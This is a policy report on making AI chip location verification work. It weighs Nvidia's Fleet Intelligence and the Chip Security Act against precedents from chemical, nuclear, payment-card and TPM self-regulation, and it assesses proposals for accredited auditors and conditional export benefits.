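Nvidia had also said that software for location checks was "technically feasible to develop". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, used that remark and the prototypes that others had built on Nvidia's H100 to rebut the trade associations. The group's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* lists Nvidia's agreement that it can implement such software as evidence that the method is proven. That goes too far, because a check that can be built may still fail against a smuggler. But the campaigners were using a company's own technology to argue for a law, as Apple's critics had done with Activation Lock.

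Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, give a reason for companies to be cautious about such admissions. In their model, self-regulation may prevent a law, but if the law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from companies that have shown they can comply. That could explain why Nvidia, by Foster's account, was relaxed about the requirements in conversation but never wrote anything down. This is only a guess, since Nvidia has given no explanation.

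US lobbying disclosure forms show which bills a lobbyist worked on but not which side the client took, so they cannot show whether companies opposed the Act. Legis1 lists Nvidia, Intel, AMD, TSMC, Google and other companies as engaged on the Act, as well as groups that support it, and counts 31 registered lobbying firms. It infers that the Act had not met serious corporate opposition, but the trade associations' letters contradict that.

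Nvidia's best-documented campaign was against another bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House support, to remove it from the 2025 defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, the act's author, told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists for this effort. Senator Elizabeth Warren was probably referring to the same campaign when she said that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill those provisions" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither senator's statement shows that Nvidia spent that money against the Chip Security Act.

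### Did Nvidia's tool slow the Act?

Nvidia demonstrated its location software privately in the autumn of 2025, while the bill was in committee, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence that December. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* described the software as a response to pressure from the White House and Congress. If so, Nvidia took the first step in Maxwell and colleagues' model by offering a voluntary measure when a law looked possible.

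The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved the Act unanimously in March 2026, three months after Fleet Intelligence appeared. Asianet Newsable reported that the sponsors cited the report on DeepSeek and recent criminal charges against alleged smugglers. Fleet Intelligence was then optional and not yet generally available, so it would have been a weak reason to delay the Act.

Nvidia strengthened its offer on 30 November by making the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Three days later, shortly before Huang testified in public, Senator Tim Scott cleared the Act for the final defence bill. After the hearing, Nvidia promoted Fleet Intelligence as a "new piece of technology", according to Eastland.

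In their reported statements, none of the Act's leading supporters cited the tool as a reason to wait, and Foster cited Nvidia's private assurance as a reason to proceed. Warren, who backs the Act, wanted every exported chip tagged so officials could tell which country it went to. A voluntary check can't do much to reassure legislators who distrust the company that runs it. Scott asked at the hearing whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Warren attacked Huang's earlier claim to have counted every chip Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, and said some had reportedly turned up in Shanghai.

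Nvidia hasn't opposed every new law. TecnoAndroid reports that the company supports efforts in Congress to give the Commerce Department's new remote access rules an explicit legal basis. Those rules affect who may use chips in foreign data centres, and Nvidia may prefer clear limits that also bind its competitors.

The effect of pre-emption is hard to isolate here because so much else happened at once. In November Huang admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly identified as a Chinese spy, a claim Beijing rejects. He resigned but returned 11 days later. Marketplace credits the affair and his testimony with reviving the chip bills, and Foster says the scandal increased his colleagues' support. The Democrats had also just won control of the next Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted the measures in the defence bill.

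The scandal may have mattered less than those accounts suggest. By 11 November the Senate's version of the defence bill already included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Infobae wrote two days later that the Senate was still considering whether to include it. If The Korea Times is right, the Act was well advanced before Huang resigned, although it might still have been dropped in negotiations, as the GAIN AI Act was a year earlier.

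No one can observe what Congress would have done if Nvidia had built nothing. The Act might have passed in 2025, or supporters might have had more trouble convincing colleagues that location checks were practical. The second possibility seems less likely, because the bill predates Nvidia's announcement by seven months and independent engineers had already built prototypes. Foster plans another bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could connect. He had told Reuters before the Chip Security Act that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, so the timing of his new plan is not good evidence of the escalation that Lyon and Maxwell predict once a company has shown what it can do.

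The events count against a strong version of the pre-emption theory, in which any credible private scheme is enough to stop a law. They provide much less evidence about whether private action weakened the Act. The House draft began to accept audits and company certifications in July 2025, the same month that the trade associations complained about tracking, and the amendment of June 2026 made the reporting of missing chips optional. The first change came months before Nvidia announced its tool, so conventional lobbying explains it better than a private standard does. The public record doesn't show who asked for the second change.

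If the Act becomes law, the Commerce Department will have to make the decisions that Congress avoided, including how to test devices and what counts as a pass. If the department then accepts Fleet Intelligence reports as proof of compliance without requiring an error rate or independent tests, Nvidia will mainly determine how strict the mandatory US location check is.

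## The conditions under which private standards work

The Commerce Department would have good reason to insist on independent tests, because companies that police themselves without outside checks have a poor record. The clearest evidence comes from the American chemical industry, where the government makes plants above a certain size publish their toxic emissions. This let researchers see whether companies that joined a voluntary programme cut their emissions faster than those that stayed out.

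### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

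King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to have a plan for reducing waste, for example, but it chose its own targets, and using less office paper could count. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

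King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each plant's releases were above or below that level.

Companies in Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The gap was narrower when King and Lenox compared plants instead of companies, with a rise of about 13 points for non-members' plants and 6 for members'. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members were cutting emissions too, but the programme doesn't seem to have been the reason.

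Whether membership slowed companies' improvement is less certain. A stricter test measured emissions relative to similar plants and compared each company only with itself over time. In that test, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the study, so there were few changes in membership to compare. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them appear to pollute more. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that Responsible Care didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

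Two problems may explain the failure. The first is adverse selection: companies with something to hide may have joined because membership made them look responsible. The second is moral hazard: members could relax because nobody outside checked their work. Membership also gave companies some protection after an accident, because they could show that they had followed accepted practice.

A dishonest chip buyer could use a location scheme the same way, by citing its enrolment in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence if investigated. Outsiders would also find it much harder to tell whether such a scheme worked. King and Lenox could assess Responsible Care only because a federal law produced emissions data for both members and non-members, and no comparable public record shows where AI chips have gone.

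### Programmes that expelled members

Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises their results. Companies that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

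Expulsion may not be what made the difference, since there were only four programmes and they served different industries. A trade body whose members mostly perform well may also find it easier to expel the occasional poor performer. Lenox offers the expulsion explanation as speculation, but it fits the idea that a company with poor standards avoids a programme that might publicly expel it.

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's safety. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered it highly successful. The institute had few members, and they competed less than chemical companies did. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator. It twice showed the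 commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry eventually changed its programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its trade association responded to the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. That removed one of the weaknesses King and Lenox had identified. But a company can pass an audit of its management system and still pollute, so the change did not by itself show that plants were cleaner.

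### What happens when regulators are watching

A regulator can make self-policing more effective without taking it over. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants regulated under the Clean Air Act to see when a promise to self-regulate led to better compliance. Plants were more likely to keep their promises if they and their competitors were under heavy regulatory surveillance, and also if they had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment.

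Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* reports the researchers' view that the regulator's "watchful eyes" matter most. Short suggested that activists could provide some of the same scrutiny. For AI chips, journalists and groups such as C4ADS, which traced smuggled GPUs through trade records, already provide a little of it, though they see only the transactions that leave evidence.

Surveillance did not make every plant keep its promises. Plants with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to do so, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. In a related study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, they found a similar divide among plants that promised to police themselves. On average, these plants had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators began to inspect them less. They found strong evidence of both effects among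 plants with clean records but none among plants with worse ones.

These results support lighter checks on chip buyers that have behaved well for years, but they suggest that new customers should not get the same treatment. A shell company has no recorded violations because it has no history, so BIS would have to treat a lack of history as a reason for more scrutiny.

Customers can also do some of the monitoring. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that were certified to ISO management standards. Companies with the same certificate could differ in how fully they complied, depending partly on how closely their customers monitored them and whether they expected customers to punish lapses.

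### Payment cards: fines by contract

Card companies have shown that a private standard can carry serious penalties. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other networks combined their security rules for businesses that handle card numbers into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its requirements include encrypting card data, limiting who can see it and testing networks for weaknesses. In 2006 the five networks set up a council to maintain the standard.

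The council doesn't fine anyone. Penalties pass down a chain of contracts:

1. A network such as Visa sets rules for the banks that process card payments for shops.
2. If a shop breaks the rules or loses card data, the network charges the shop's bank.
3. The bank recovers the money from the shop under its own contract with it.
4. If the shop still doesn't comply, the bank can stop processing its card payments.

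After thieves broke into the computers of the American shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged the company's two banks about $13.3 million, which they collected from Genesco. Genesco denied breaking the rules and sued Visa. A retailer that disputes such a charge has to argue with the organisation that helped write the standard, decided that the retailer had broken it, and imposed the charge.

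Few shops can do without card payments, so the threat is credible. Even so, many businesses don't comply all the time. Verizon, which sells security assessments, reported that 55.4% of the organisations in its sample met every requirement at an interim check in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. One missing control counts as a failure, and the sample was not random. But the figures suggest that many companies prepare for their annual assessment and then stop meeting some of the requirements.

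Passing an annual assessment also doesn't guarantee security. The retailer Target received its certificate in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen the details of some 40 million payment cards from its systems. Large merchants usually choose and pay an outside assessor, while many smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

Three US states turned parts of the private scheme into law. In 2007, Minnesota copied one central rule, a ban on keeping the most sensitive card data after a payment has gone through, and made offenders repay banks' costs after a breach. Nevada went furthest. From 2010, it required businesses that accept cards to follow the current version of PCI DSS, so the card networks' council could change what Nevada law required by publishing a new version. Washington made certain negligent businesses liable for the cost of replacing cards, but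 protected those that had passed an assessment within the previous year. A company in Target's position could have benefited from that protection, which shows the danger of treating a certificate as proof.

The card networks also had a strong reason to want the standard to work, since fraud costs their member banks money and makes customers wary of using cards. Nvidia loses little directly when someone smuggles a chip it has already sold. It could lose access to foreign markets if the US government tightens export controls, so its interest in stopping smugglers depends heavily on what the government does.

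### The Trusted Platform Module: required by the buyer

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is closer to chip governance in its technology. It is a security component that stores keys and signs evidence about a computer's firmware. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, publishes the specification. In the 2000s, manufacturers built the module mainly into business computers, and many owners never turned it on.

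In 2007 the US Defense Department told its offices to buy new computers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) where such models were available. ISO and IEC adopted the TPM specification as an international standard in 2009 and adopted TPM 2.0 in 2015. Microsoft required TPM 2.0 in most new Windows PCs from July 2016. In October 2021 it made TPM 2.0 an official requirement for Windows 11, including on computers people already owned.

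It is hard to say how much each step contributed. ISO adoption made the specification easier for governments to cite, but it didn't require anyone to buy a TPM. The Defense Department could influence the companies that sold to it but not the much larger market for home computers. Microsoft's rules reached nearly every maker of Windows PCs and probably did the most to spread TPMs beyond offices.

Most computer owners have no reason to cheat their own TPM. Video games are an exception. CNAS notes that many games use the module to help prevent cheating, and there the owner may well be the person it is meant to stop. The game company can refuse to let a player join if the check fails. This is the closest parallel here to a smuggler with an AI chip, except that the smuggler's chip keeps working after it fails a location check.

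The module's history also shows that laboratory certification can miss serious flaws. In 2017 researchers discovered that TPMs and smart cards from the German company Infineon had been creating weak keys. Anyone with the public key could calculate the secret one, for up to about $40,000 in rented computing for a common key length. The products had passed government-recognised security certification, including FIPS 140 validation. A similar flaw in an AI chip would let a smuggler copy the chip's identity to a computer in an approved country without opening the chip's package.

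### Six conditions

Six conditions seem to help a private standard change behaviour: a credible threat of public rules, independent checks, sanctions severe enough to deter violations, a buyer or gatekeeper with leverage, open participation, and a duty to revise the standard. The evidence for them is uneven, and each has at least one counterexample.

Nuclear safety is the best example of a credible public threat. The smartphone industry's pledge also came while states were drafting laws. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King lists the threat of regulation, or pressure from campaigners, among the features that effective programmes share. But Responsible Care was a response to public hostility, so outside pressure can create a programme without making it work. Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to keep promises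 they had made without an explicit threat. Perhaps companies that expect regulators to keep watching take their promises seriously, while those that sign up to escape a particular penalty do as little as they can. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds the day before its chief executive first appeared before Congress, which looks more like the second case.

The contrast between nuclear power and Responsible Care supports independent checks, as does the research on regulatory surveillance. King and Lenox argue that the checkers must be well informed, and must be outsiders so that they judge fairly. Target's certificate and Infineon's weak keys show that outside assessors can still miss important weaknesses. Target's assessment also covered only one point in time, and attackers had weeks to find something the assessor hadn't. Testers would need to keep trying to fool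 a location scheme after its initial test.

Evidence from the four trade association programmes and from Christmann and Taylor's certified companies supports using sanctions. But compliance with PCI DSS fell by half between 2016 and 2019 even though the networks could still impose fines, which is a reason not to rely on sanctions too heavily. Lenox points out that US antitrust law also limits the sanctions an industry group can use, because it prevents companies from jointly boycotting a competitor and makes collective fines risky, leaving expulsion as the main penalty. A single company usually has more freedom to choose its customers, so Nvidia can refuse to supply a suspicious buyer more easily than a consortium of chipmakers could agree to do so.

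PCI DSS and the TPM both spread because a gatekeeper controlled something others needed. Roberts and Ziosi describe a similar pattern in supply chains, where a dominant buyer demands certificates from its suppliers. They doubt this will work as well for AI in general, because so many kinds of business use the models. The approach suits AI chips better, since Nvidia sells so many of them. But a gatekeeper enforces only what it cares about, and the certified companies in China show that suppliers may do only as much as their customers check.

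Of the conditions, open participation has the weakest case for being necessary. King includes a forum for negotiating new rules in his list of useful features, and ISO's adoption of the TPM gave national standards bodies a say in the text. But the card networks control PCI DSS, and it has reached far more businesses than most open standards. American retailers have complained about that control for years but have been unable to stop accepting cards. Openness has more effect on whether a standard is fair and whether foreign governments will accept it than on whether companies comply.

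No study here isolates the effect of revising a standard, but the case for revision is easy to make. TPM 2.0 let manufacturers move away from an ageing cryptographic method, and PCI DSS has gone through four major versions. But Microsoft's switch to TPM 2.0 also left many working computers officially unable to run Windows 11, and a similar rule for AI chips could strand equipment worth far more. A duty to revise therefore needs to specify how long older products can stay in use.

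All of this evidence is limited because it concerns businesses that usually weren't trying to defeat the system, even if a chemical company neglected its duties or a shop left card data exposed. In a chip location scheme, some of the regulated owners will themselves be smugglers. The closest comparison in the research is the group of plants with bad records, which responded least to self-regulation.

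### Auditors accredited by BIS

Several proposals would supply conditions that AI hardware now lacks. IAPS proposes that BIS accredit private auditors to check exported chips on its behalf. Avellar and Grunewald noted in July 2026 that no such system existed, and referred to a separate IAPS report for the details. They wrote that BIS, the exporting company or an accredited auditor could carry out the checks. An auditor could visit a data centre or direct a live video tour, choosing what the camera shows.

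The main attraction of using auditors is that their number could grow with exports, while BIS has a small staff. Auditors could also compare what a customer says it does with its company records, a check that no signal from a chip can replace. But these methods only detect violations, and Avellar and Grunewald say BIS would still have to investigate suspicious cases and punish offenders.

The arrangement resembles the accredited laboratories of FIPS 140. It would share a weakness with PCI DSS if exporters could choose and pay their own auditors, because an auditor who found too many problems might lose customers. BIS could assign the auditors itself, or send a second auditor to a random sample of sites. It should also withdraw accreditation from auditors who miss obvious diversion, for the same reason that trade associations need to expel bad members.

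### Export benefits for secured chips

A government can also create demand for security features. CNAS proposes that licences to export chips to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates should normally be granted if the chips have secure location verification and normally refused if they don't. Chipmakers would then compete to build better location verification, because it would give them access to those markets.

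Tao Burga, a co-author of the CNAS paper, later drafted the text of a rule in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. He started from a licence exception that let each company in many countries import up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year, worth about $42.5 million. He proposed cutting that limit to 200 chips, or about $5 million, in countries where he suspected diversion. Buyers could have kept the higher limit for chips with a new "High Security" certificate from BIS.

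To earn the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show either that officials could regularly confirm a chip had not moved to a forbidden destination, or that the chip would become much less useful for prohibited work such as training powerful models. Either feature would also have to resist tampering. Burga wanted the cost of defeating it to rise with the number of chips, so that a smuggler couldn't use one trick on thousands. The chipmaker would supply the evidence, since BIS lacks the money and expertise to do all the testing. BIS could withdraw the certificate if someone found a way around the protection.

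This design largely avoids the danger that a weak check will encourage more exports. Secured chips would keep the existing limit and unsecured ones would face a lower one, so a worthless certificate would leave the country no worse off than before. The lower limit alone would not stop a determined smuggler. Buying 2,400 chips, as in the Malaysian case that CNAS described, would take two shell companies under the old limit and twelve under the new one. At a few thousand dollars each, twelve shell companies would still cost little compared with the chips, but they would give investigators more chances to notice a pattern.

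Burga built the proposal on the country tiers of January 2025, which BIS abandoned that May, so its numbers no longer fit any rule. The principle could still apply to the licences that exporters have needed since November 2026 for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries. BIS could favour applications for chips that pass an independently tested check. Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. The major American cloud providers now offer services that meet the requirement and advertise their compliance.

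Lenox suggests that governments could give members of a self-regulatory programme easier permits or preference in public contracts, but only if the programme keeps out companies that don't comply. Rewarding buyers just for enrolling in Fleet Intelligence would attract those who most need to look respectable.

### RAND's four models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on interviews with experts. It concerns how AI developers protect their models from theft and misuse, but the choices about oversight are much the same for chips. It concludes that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied.

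| RAND's model | How it binds companies | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Law covering all high-risk developers, with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Only authorised developers can sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Voluntary membership; outside audits and a public register; members can lose certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
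| Self-regulation with government help | Nothing binding; government shares intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. They fit the evidence from the chemical industry well, but PCI DSS suggests that industry certification can do better than "medium to low" when companies can't practically leave the scheme.

The second model would need the most adjustment for chips. It relies on companies wanting to sell to the US government, which matters to a chipmaker but not to a data centre in Malaysia. An export licence would have a similar effect on the data centre, which can't get the chips without one. The Chip Security Act belongs mainly to the first model, though it could move towards the third if Commerce accepted companies' own certifications without much checking.

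Mitch and colleagues think the choice between private and public standards should depend mostly on how dangerous the technology is and whether the market already rewards security. Chip buyers gain little from a location check, so the second factor is a strong reason for a government-enforced standard.

### Slow bodies and fast ones

A body that needs two years to agree on a text has difficulty revising it. Roberts and Ziosi propose that international standards organisations handle "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand, while newer and faster institutions write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. The two groups would form partnerships so that companies couldn't pick whichever body had the most lenient rules.

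Chip standards divide fairly neatly along the same line. Engineers have decades of experience with key protection and message formats, so ISO or the IETF could standardise those parts and revise them every few years. Nobody has much experience of smugglers attacking a location check. A smaller technical group would have to maintain the timing method, the list of known tricks and the placement of landmark servers, and might need to change them within days of an attack.

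The proposal doesn't specify who would run the faster body. If Nvidia's engineers staffed it because they knew the most, it would be fast but not independent. A NIST-convened group of several chipmakers, outside researchers and BIS officials could be nearly as fast. CNAS also wants NIST to collect existing hardware security standards and identify the gaps, which would require funding.

### How AI chips measure up

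The ratings below are this report's own assessment of location checks in early December 2026. Checks on a chip's identity and firmware would score better on openness, because consortia wrote most of the formats.

| Condition | Present state | Met? | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threat of public rules | Congressional leaders have agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill | Yes, for now | Passing the Act and keeping its deadline |
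| Independent checks | Nvidia has published no error rate or timing method; BIS can audit but has few staff | No | Auditors accredited by BIS; published trials against people paid to cheat |
| Sanctions that hurt | Nvidia can withhold chips but has announced no penalties; existing law punishes proven diversion | Partly | Penalties under the Act; loss of export benefits |
| Gatekeeper with leverage | Nvidia has power over repeat customers but little over a buyer who plans one large order | Partly | Licence conditions that also bind resellers |
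| Open participation | No public sign of a consensus standard for chip location | No | A NIST group, followed by a recognised standards body |
| Duty to revise | Nvidia can update its tool but has no obligation to | No | Regular review under the Act; a fast technical group for new attacks |

Independent checks should come first. Without them, a company can't punish diversion it never learns about, and officials can't tell which attacks a revision should address. The credible threat of legislation is the condition most likely to disappear, because it depends on Congress's attention. If the Act passed and Commerce then approved an untested tool, the chipmaker would have satisfied the law and have less reason to improve the tool.
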